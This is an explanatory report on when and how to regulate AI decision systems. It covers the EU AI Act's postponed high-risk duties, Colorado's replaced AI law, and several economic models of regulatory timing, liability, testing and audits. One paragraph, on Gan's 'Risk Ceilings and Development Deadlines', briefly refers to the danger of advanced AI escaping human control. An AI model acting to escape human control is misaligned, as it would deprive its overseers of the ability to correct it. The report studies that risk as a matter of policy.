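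The EU's AI Act is binding law and applies to companies as well as public bodies. It entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties were due to apply later. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI that helps decide who receives public benefits, credit, life or health insurance, a job or a place in education. The high-risk category also covers many uses in policing, asylum, border control and the courts.

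The Act covers software that infers how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. It therefore probably would not have covered Robodebt or South Africa's bank check. A provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting documents, and does not profile people.

To see how the duties fit together, suppose Elena's bank now buys an AI model to score loan applicants like her, and an employee makes the final decision.

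- Article 14 requires the provider to design the model so that the employee can understand its limits, notice faults, interpret the score and disregard or reverse it. The design must also help him stay aware of automation bias.
- Article 26 requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the model, keep its logs for at least six months and tell Elena that it is using the model.
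- Article 27 requires the bank to assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses the model. It must identify who could be harmed, how people will oversee the model and how it will handle complaints, and then notify a regulator of the results. This duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer does not have to do it.
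- Article 86 lets Elena ask for a clear explanation of the model's part in the refusal and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 applies even when a decision is not solely automated. A driver like the fourth man in the Amsterdam Uber case could therefore use it even though a human had closed his account, as long as the software counted as high-risk AI. Articles 14 and 26 also address the problem seen in Australia's home care program, which lacked an override.

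The Act does less to ensure that human oversight catches errors. Article 14 calls for effective oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025), a paper by the EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS), defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of a system's decisions. Many reviewers in the experiments described earlier would not meet this standard.

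### The 2026 postponement

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in credit scoring and recruitment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

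EU negotiations failed in late April, but negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval on 29 June. The regulation came into force six days before the EU's deadline, when the old duties would have applied.

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the official aims as simplifying the law, reducing its burden and dealing with problems in applying it. One problem was that the technical standards companies were meant to follow were late. The European Commission was also supposed to publish guidelines by February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, but Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that these were still a draft when the final text of the Omnibus appeared in July. A company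 could therefore have spent heavily on compliance before learning that its system was not high-risk.

Digital rights groups objected that the delay would weaken people's protection. The EU institutions had caused much of the uncertainty, but the people whom companies and agencies assess will have to wait longer for the law's protections. Companies that prepared on time also lose some of their advantage over those that did not.

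The EU could have postponed fewer of the Act's duties. A provider may need technical standards to know how to test and document a model under the Act, but a bank does not need them to train its reviewers, give them authority to reverse a score or tell applicants that it uses AI. The assessment required by Article 27 also mostly covers the bank's own procedures. Applying these duties on time would still have required knowing which systems were high-risk, but the Act's list is fairly clear about credit scoring and recruitment.

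It is less certain whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the postponed duties as most of those in Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the Act's general start date in August 2026 did not change, except for provisions with their own dates. Elena could argue that she already has the right. The bank could answer that the right depends on the rules in Chapter III that define a high-risk system, which do not apply yet.

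The delay may also have effects after it ends. The 2024 Act largely exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. It gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their systems comply. If the exemption moves with the new start date, a company that launches a recruitment tool in 2027 could keep using it under the old rules for years. The company would have less reason to improve the design, because a significant change would make the new duties apply to the tool.

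### Colorado's first law and its replacement

In May 2024, Colorado became the first US state with a comprehensive AI law. The law covered companies that developed or used AI systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions about work, housing, credit, insurance, health care or education. These companies had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by the software. Companies that used such a system also had to run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact at least once a year.

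The law also gave individuals rights. A company had to notify people before using the system to make a decision about them. If the decision went against someone, the company had to give its main reasons, let the person correct inaccurate data, and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

Governor Jared Polis had doubts about Colorado's AI law when he signed it and called for changes before it took effect. Legislators moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains that x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in court, and that the attorney general promised not to enforce it while legislators worked on a replacement. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the rewrite to wider worries about overregulation and to the Trump administration's efforts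 to block state AI laws.

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Its sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News that the earlier law had been "pretty aggressive". The new law covers automated decision-making technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" an important decision. National Law Review explains this phrase as meaning that the technology plays a meaningful role in the decision.

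| | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that software is in use | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Yes | Yes |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of an adverse decision | Where technically feasible | "Meaningful" human review |
| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Exemption for small companies using the software | Partial | No |
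| Start | Never took effect | Decisions from 1 January 2027 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that x.AI's lawsuit might delay the new date.

Ordinary civil rights law still prohibits discrimination, such as rejecting applicants because of their race, but the replacement no longer requires companies to look for unequal results before anyone complains. A woman who learns why a recruitment tool rejected her can correct a wrong employment date, but she usually can't tell from her own result that the tool rejects women twice as often as equally qualified men.

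The legislature had some reason to keep the individual rights and drop the assessments, because people can use notice and human review, while a company may treat an assessment as paperwork. Canada's experience shows that even a published questionnaire can reveal little about what officials do. But the new law depends on people contesting decisions, and most patients whose insurers refuse them care never appeal. A regulator could check undisputed cases by randomly sampling the records that companies must keep.

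### What the rules prevented

Colorado's first law never applied, so it could have prevented harm only if companies changed their systems while preparing for it. The same is true so far of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Preparation may have led some companies to test a model or drop a risky one, but there is no reliable count of such changes.

Canada's directive has been in use long enough to study, but the available evidence is a count of assessments, which doesn't show how many mistakes were avoided. A better test would compare systems before and after their assessments and record which systems departments changed or abandoned. Researchers could also compare error rates in departments that follow the directive with those in exempt bodies such as the tax agency, although differences in their work would make the results hard to interpret.

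Duties like those in Canada's directive might have helped in the Robodebt case. The directive would have required the department that ran the scheme to consult its lawyers from the start. That might not have been enough, since officials kept another department's legal warning from Cabinet, but a published peer review would have been harder to hide.

Deployment continued while the rules were late or incomplete. Das and colleagues found that 39% of the systems in Canada's register, or about 160, were in production and another 44% were in development, with growth since 2022. The EU delayed its rules for credit, employment and similar systems by 16 months, and Colorado postponed its law twice, by a total of 11 months. Companies in both places do not have to publish a full list of their systems, so the number of people affected during those months is unknown.

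Older law still applied in the meantime. The Dutch fine against Uber under Article 22 of the GDPR came 15 days after the AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to begin. The fine punished past suspensions, whereas Articles 26 and 27 of the AI Act would require the companies and agencies they cover to arrange human oversight before their systems affect anyone.

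## Models of when to regulate

Canada, the EU and Colorado all had to choose rules before anyone could observe much of the harm they wanted to prevent. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described this difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government can change it easily but does not know what will go wrong. By the time the harm is obvious, people and organisations depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

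For example, a benefits agency that is testing a prototype can change its formula in a day. Five years later the agency has a long contract with the vendor, has lost the staff who did the work by hand, and has promised the savings to the treasury.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), he favoured governance that adapts to new evidence. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, connect his work with later efforts to make innovators responsible and accountable. A government can learn more early on by running pilots, and can make late changes cheaper by signing short contracts and keeping some staff who can still do the work. Researchers have since built formal models of whether to act early or wait, and the models give different answers because their assumptions about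 how a government learns differ.

### Kim's two curves

Taeyoon Kim, an independent researcher, tried to quantify the burden of late rules in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026). Kim draws one S-curve for the spread of generative AI and another for the rules that cover it. Each curve rises from 0 to 1, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near its maximum. The "social burden" is the area between the curves while the technology is ahead of the rules, so a burden of 1.5 is equivalent to a year and a half of full use with no rules.

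The technology curve is

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.386 (*t* − 1))),

where *t* is the number of years since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The 1.386 sets how steeply the curve rises. Kim derives it from an estimate that the computing power used to train AI doubles every six months. The technology reaches its midpoint after one year.

The curve for the rules depends on two numbers. The start lag, *L*, is the 1.67 years from ChatGPT's launch to August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force. Kim assumes that the rules had reached 10% of their eventual coverage by then. The rollout, *D*, is the time they take to get from 10% to 90%, which Kim sets at two years, the Act's original general timetable. Because the S-curve is symmetrical, the rules reach 50% halfway through the rollout, at *L* + *D*/2, or 2.67 years after ChatGPT's launch.

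Kim compares this baseline with starting a year earlier and with finishing the rollout a year faster. The last row of the table applies the same formulas to the AI Act's postponed high-risk duties, with *D* set to the 3.33 years from August 2024 to December 2027.

| Scenario | *L* (years) | *D* (years) | Midpoint of the rules | Burden (years) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 1.51 | |
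| Start a year earlier | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 0.54 | −64.2% |
| Roll out a year faster | 1.67 | 1.00 | 2.17 | 1.05 | −30.3% |
| Postponed duties | 1.67 | 3.33 | 3.34 | 2.18 | +44.5% |

Kim concludes that starting earlier is about 2.1 times as effective as rolling out faster, and that governments should issue preliminary guidelines quickly instead of waiting for a perfect law.

The two-to-one advantage comes from the midpoint formula. When two S-curves both rise from 0 to 1, the area between them is roughly the distance between their midpoints. In the baseline that distance is 1.67 years, and the burden is slightly smaller because Kim starts counting only at ChatGPT's launch. Cutting *L* by a year moves the midpoint of the rules a full year earlier, while cutting *D* by a year moves it only six months because the formula divides *D* by two. The burden therefore falls by 0.97 for *L* and 0.46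 for *D*. Kim derives the same ratio algebraically before running the simulation, so the simulation is not separate evidence for it.

If the technology had reached its midpoint on the day ChatGPT launched, the reductions would be about 46% and 23%, still a ratio of two to one. But the two reductions are equal if the rules take effect all at once, with coverage jumping from zero to 100% at the end of the rollout. The baseline burden is then 2.53, and taking a year off either *L* or *D* reduces it to 1.58.

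The jump describes the AI Act's high-risk duties better than Kim's curves do, because those duties start on a fixed date. Kim's curves assume that companies comply gradually during the delay, so a postponement of 1.33 years adds 0.67 to the burden. Under the jump, where nobody complies before the deadline, the same postponement adds 1.32.

### What the curves leave out

Kim acknowledges that the model rests on theoretical assumptions rather than historical data, and that its percentages are not precise predictions. The model includes no data on actual decisions, such as how many people a system wrongly refused, and the growth of computing power is a poor substitute. On Kim's curve, generative AI had reached 94% of its full effect on society three years after ChatGPT's launch, but many systems that deny people benefits do not use generative AI. One example is MiDAS, which Michigan introduced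 in about 2013.

The model also counts people as protected once a rule is in force. Robodebt broke a law that was already in force when the scheme began, so the start lag was zero or less. Kim's method would assign the scheme almost no burden, although the government unlawfully collected hundreds of millions of dollars. The measure would be more useful if the second curve tracked the share of wrong decisions prevented or corrected.

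Kim's model counts any gap between the curves as harm, so it leaves out the technology's benefits. If a rule had stopped Wisconsin from using software to clear its pandemic backlog, the model would count that only as an improvement.

The model also leaves out the harm a bad rule can do. Australia regulated its home care algorithm from the first day, and the rules stop assessors from correcting it. Companies can also learn to satisfy a rule without behaving better. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates this in markets with rules that a computer can check. A regulator that learned by trial and error led to less harm than fixed rules of this kind, but it also changed its rules the most. Guardrails based on outcomes were associated with less harm to consumers. The simulation shows that gaming can arise under certain conditions, but not how common it is.

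These omissions all make early action look better than it may be. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives a reason to act early that Kim's model also omits. When systems are closely connected, one failure can spread to others, so the harm from delay can multiply while the burden of early safeguards only adds up. The Dutch fraud blacklist could spread harm in this way, because staff consulted it when they built other risk models. In Robodebt, by contrast, another month of delay mostly meant another month of false debts. The argument for acting early is therefore stronger for shared databases than for a program that calculates one benefit.

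### Learning from use and from waiting

A government that waits may learn more about a technology, but how much it learns may depend on whether people use the technology in the meantime. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) compares two ways of learning about harms. In "lab learning", researchers discover harms over time whether or not anyone uses the technology. In "learning by doing", harms are discovered only through use, and wider use makes discovery more likely. An earlier model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assumed lab learning and favoured delay.

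Gans's model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* in each period, but with probability *μ* it also causes a larger harm *d*. Full use in the first period reveals whether the harm exists. If the government can then withdraw the technology, full adoption is worthwhile when

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* > 0,

where *δ* is the weight given to the second period. The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last is the benefit of continuing if the technology proves harmless.

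Suppose a benefits program saves €100 million a year but has a 26% chance of also causing €400 million a year in harm. The expected result in the first year is a loss of €4 million. If the agency can stop a harmful program after the first year, the expected gain in the second year is €74 million, because the program continues only in the 74% of cases where it is harmless. Adopting the program therefore has an expected gain of €70 million over two years, although a minister who looked only at the first year would have rejected it.

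If the agency cannot undo the adoption, starting at full scale loses €8 million on average. Starting at half scale and expanding if nothing goes wrong gains €13.5 million on average, even though the smaller launch has only half the chance of revealing the harm. Never starting gains nothing. When a decision is irreversible, a limited launch can therefore be better than both a full launch and a ban.

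In practice, reversibility is a matter of degree. Michigan could stop its software from making fraud findings, but it could not undo the months in which people had lost part of their pay. In Gans's model, a government can end future harm by withdrawing a technology, but this does not compensate past victims. The government also has to act when it discovers the harm. In the Robodebt case, the department kept using its method even though it had evidence against it before launch and lost in the tribunal.

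Laboratory tests can miss harms that depend on how people respond. A test of MiDAS on old files could have exposed its faulty comparison of wages, but it could not have shown how many claimants would never open the questionnaire, which a small pilot could have measured.

### A cap on the pace of scaling

The half-scale launch resembles a more general policy in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), which models a regulator who can learn both from use and from waiting. A technology is either beneficial or harmful, and its scale can only grow. A company chooses how fast to expand and may know more than the regulator. It also gives gains more weight relative to losses to society than the regulator does, so it is more willing to take risks.

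The regulator sets an adaptive speed limit, a maximum scale for each period based on what the regulator has learned so far. The company pays nothing if it stays below the limit, but it may not exceed it. The regulator raises the limit if early results look good and stops further growth if they look bad.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. Whatever the company knows, and however much it likes risk within the terms of the model, society does at least as well as if the regulator had chosen the pace directly. Because the company is more willing to take risks, it may want to expand faster than the regulator would, and the limit prevents this. If the company goes slower than the limit allows, it has probably seen a reason for caution that should persuade society too, since it persuaded a company that likes risk. The regulator can therefore leave the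 company free to slow down.

They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only policy that has that guarantee and that the regulator would still want to follow later. If the regulator would later want to abandon the policy, a company might expand or hold back in the hope of a better deal.

A speed limit on deployment would suit a welfare program whose errors take time to appear. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a month with software that gets 3% of them wrong, and appeals take six months to reveal this. A full launch would produce 18,000 wrong decisions before the agency learned of the problem. If the agency limited the software to 5% of cases, it would still have to wait six months for the appeals, but the software would make only 900 wrong decisions in that time.

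The limit leads to more errors if the software is more accurate than the staff. If staff get 6% of decisions wrong, they make 17,100 more errors in the other 570,000 cases than the software would have made. An agency needs to know how often its staff are wrong before it can judge whether the limit protects people. It could also shorten the wait by having experts re-examine a random sample of decisions in the first month.

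The theorem does not determine what the limit should be, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it and how to enforce it. They also think the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments was, in hindsight, premature, because people have since learned a great deal from scaling without it causing significant harm.

Their guarantee is also less useful when an organisation profits from harming people. In the model, a company's interests differ from society's, but a harmful technology is still bad for the company. An insurer that keeps the money it saves by wrongly refusing claims may have no such reason to slow down. If it expands as far as it can, society's safety depends on what the regulator knows. In the model, the regulator learns from the technology's use and the passage of time. But Australian and Dutch officials gave false information to the bodies investigating them, and a regulator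 who relied on such reports could have raised the limit when it should have stopped the growth. To set the limit safely, a regulator needs independent access to the organisation's records.

Waiting also has little value if nobody uses the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for a different danger, the loss of human control over advanced AI. In the model, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

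In Gan's scenario, research must cut the danger of the final model to about a fifty-seventh. Even if a laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety, this would take at least 17.2 months at the assumed productivity. The laboratory has 30 months, so the promises are incompatible if research is less than 57% as productive as assumed. The inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measurements. But the same reasoning applies to an ordinary benefits system, because a 16-month postponement helps claimants only if agencies spend it testing their software and training reviewers.

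### Testing, approval and liability

A government could instead let companies decide when to launch and make them pay for any harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that full liability would give a developer the right incentives by making it count everyone's losses as its own. Liability is less effective when a developer can lose no more than its revenue from the product.

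Suppose a program would earn €5 million and has a 10% chance of causing €100 million in harm. The expected harm is €10 million, more than the program would earn, so nobody should release it untested. But the developer can be made to pay at most €5 million. Its expected liability is only €500,000, so it releases the program.

Mandatory testing on a small group solves this problem in the 2023 model. If the test reveals the harm, the developer withdraws the program because it knows liability would take all its revenue. If the test finds no harm, the developer can release the program. Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that when testing is cheap, combining it with liability comes close to the social optimum without a regulator having to approve each release. Approval alone would not be enough, because developers would still choose designs that were too risky.

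Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) later changed the model and reached a different main result. In the new version, developers can be more optimistic than society about the risks, and a test leaves some uncertainty. In the example, a developer that puts the chance of harm at 2% expects to pay €2 million even under unlimited liability. It still expects a profit of €3 million, so it releases the program. The regulator cannot easily correct for this with a tax, because it does not know what each developer believes, and developers could pretend to be pessimistic to lower their tax.

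The 2026 solution is mandatory testing followed by the regulator's approval. The regulator first decides whether the uncertainty is high enough to require a test on a limited number of users. If it isn't, the developer can release the program immediately. After seeing the results of a test, the regulator allows a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the program. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs.

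This result depends on Guerreiro and colleagues' choice to measure welfare using society's estimate of the risk, which the regulator shares. If the developer's lower estimate is accurate instead, the same procedure can block a useful program. Independent test results therefore matter more than the regulator's initial opinion. The model also leaves out the fixed costs of testing, which could seriously burden a small company.

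Liability is also weaker when the developer or user is a public body, because taxpayers pay the damages. Approval may not work much better if the approving office answers to the minister who wants the savings. Guerreiro and colleagues describe the EU as closer to testing and approval, and the United States as relying more on liability. But the Michigan and UnitedHealth cases show that American claimants can take years to establish which claims they may bring, so in practice developers may expect to pay even less than in the model.

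### Rules before training, before deployment and after

A regulator can also intervene between building a system and using it. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, distinguish rules about what happens before a model is trained, about the trained model before deployment, and about its results. They argue that the middle stage is a special opportunity because a regulator can run a trained model on thousands of test cases before it affects anyone, whereas nobody can write down in advance how a loan officer will judge every application.

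Models of when to regulate distinguish when a rule applies from when a regulator checks compliance. For example, a ban on using nationality applies before a model is trained, but a regulator could check compliance when it grants a licence, when the model is finished, or after people complain. The Dutch data protection authority checked the childcare benefits model only after it had been in use for years.

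In the worked example, a lender chooses between risky and conservative lending. Risky lending gives more people credit, but leaves some with debts they cannot repay if the economy turns bad. The lender always prefers risky lending, while the regulator wants it only when the training data suggest a good economy.

The data look favourable three-quarters of the time, and the economy then turns out well in two cases out of three. Otherwise, the data show that the economy will certainly be bad. Gillis and colleagues assign points to each outcome and compare several policies, where *c* is the cost of an audit:

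| Policy | Regulator's expected score | Lender's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy penalty after a bad result | 2 | 2.5 |
| Audit before every deployment | 2.75 − *c* | 3.75 |
| Audit only after a bad result | 2.75 − *c*/4 | 3.75 |

The heavy penalty makes the lender too cautious. Even when the data look favourable, there is a one-in-three chance of a bad economy, and the lender would be punished for it. It therefore always lends conservatively, and the regulator gains nothing overall. An audit checks whether the lender made a reasonable choice with the data it had, so the lender is not punished for bad luck.

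If the lender behaves well, bad results occur a quarter of the time, so auditing only after a bad result costs a quarter as much as auditing every time. The threat of an audit is enough to keep the lender honest, though this depends on the numbers in the example. Gillis and colleagues note that a lighter penalty, which removed the lender's profit without imposing a further loss, would also produce the right choices here.

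The cheaper audit works because the regulator can see that borrowers have failed to repay. A wrongful refusal is much harder to see. If a health insurer wrongly refuses care and the patient does not appeal, the insurer's results will not show the mistake. Checks made only after a bad result would therefore miss most of the harm, so the case for examining the system before deployment is stronger for benefits and health care than for unpaid loans.

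Green's proposal to test human oversight before use belongs to the same middle stage. Such a test cannot show everything about live use, so it complements a limited launch.

### The case for relying on existing law

Legislators may know too little to write good rules at any of these stages. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that legislators should usually leave new technologies to general law, such as the rules on fraud, contracts, compensation for harm and due process. These rules do not depend on predictions about a particular machine, and judges can adapt them case by case.

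Dickinson sees a pattern from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people first admire a technology, then fear it and then demand a special law. Legislators have to guess how the technology will develop. Large companies have more to gain from influencing the rules than ordinary voters do, and can afford to comply with them, so rules meant to restrain these companies may protect them from smaller competitors. Officials may also enforce the rules selectively. The procedures for changing a rule can be so burdensome that an agency leaves an outdated one in place. Dickinson accepts some new law, but wants changes to be rare, modest and general.

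Several cases support this position. Courts found Robodebt, MiDAS and the humanities grant cancellations open to challenge under law that had nothing to do with AI. Colorado's first AI law was repealed before it could help anyone, and Australia's home care rules made a questionable design choice legally binding. In both places, legislators acted before they had good evidence of what would work.

The strongest objection to relying on general law is that it may prohibit a harm without giving anyone a practical way to stop it early. Courts usually act only when someone brings a claim, and a claimant needs to know that software was involved and what it did. Grant Bauserman had a right to due process when Michigan took his tax refund, but the state's highest court did not settle whether he could seek damages until more than seven years later. The 2026 model by Guerreiro and colleagues shows that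 the threat of paying later may not deter a developer who underestimates the harm.

Legislators can address this without predicting which technology will become dominant. They can require agencies to keep records, tell people when software has influenced a decision, test systems before launching them widely, and let a competent person correct mistakes. These duties would have been as useful for MiDAS's fixed rules as for a language model, and they would make general law easier to enforce. They also fit Dickinson's preference for general rules. His objections apply much more strongly to a statute that prescribes a particular model design or, like Australia's home care rules, a particular result.

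General duties can still become empty paperwork, and large companies can meet them more easily than small ones. A legislature could limit these problems by applying the duties only to decisions with serious effects and by requiring a review of the rules after a few years. Canada has amended its directive three times, so procedural rules do not have to become fixed. The directive is easier to amend than a statute but harder for an individual to enforce.

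### Data that could test the models

Known scandals are a poor test of these models because they include only systems where something went wrong. Researchers would need records from a broad sample of systems, including those that worked well and those that agencies abandoned before launch. For each system, the records should give the number of decisions per month and the dates of the first pilot, the full launch, the first warning, the first binding rule or ruling, and the actual correction. Researchers could then replace Kim's assumed curves with measured ones and check whether an earlier start prevents more harm than a faster rollout.

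They would also need error rates that do not depend on appeals. If experts re-examine 1,000 randomly chosen decisions and find 30 wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 2% and 4%. The same experts should examine decisions by staff working without the software, to measure its benefits as well as its harms. Agencies and companies would have to record what they spent complying with the rules and how long useful systems were delayed.

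A staggered launch could show whether an agency discovers software faults through wider use or simply with time. The agency could introduce the same software in randomly chosen offices, using it for 5% of cases in some and 50% in others. If faults come to light much sooner in the second group, the agency is learning from wider use. If they appear after the same number of months in both, it is mostly learning by waiting and has little reason to expose more people. Medicare's WISeR pilot began in all six states at once, which rules out this comparison between them.

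Regulators could test the argument that developers are too optimistic by asking vendors to file a forecast of their system's error rate before launch, then comparing it with the measured rate. If the forecasts are usually accurate, liability may be enough for companies that can afford to pay damages. If they are regularly too low, the case for independent approval is stronger.

The dispute over general law is harder to test, because places that pass special laws also differ in other ways from places that don't. Colorado's new law takes effect in January 2027, and Britain and the EU now have different rules for solely automated decisions. Researchers could follow the same company's software across these borders and measure how long it takes to correct wrong decisions, including decisions about people who never complain.
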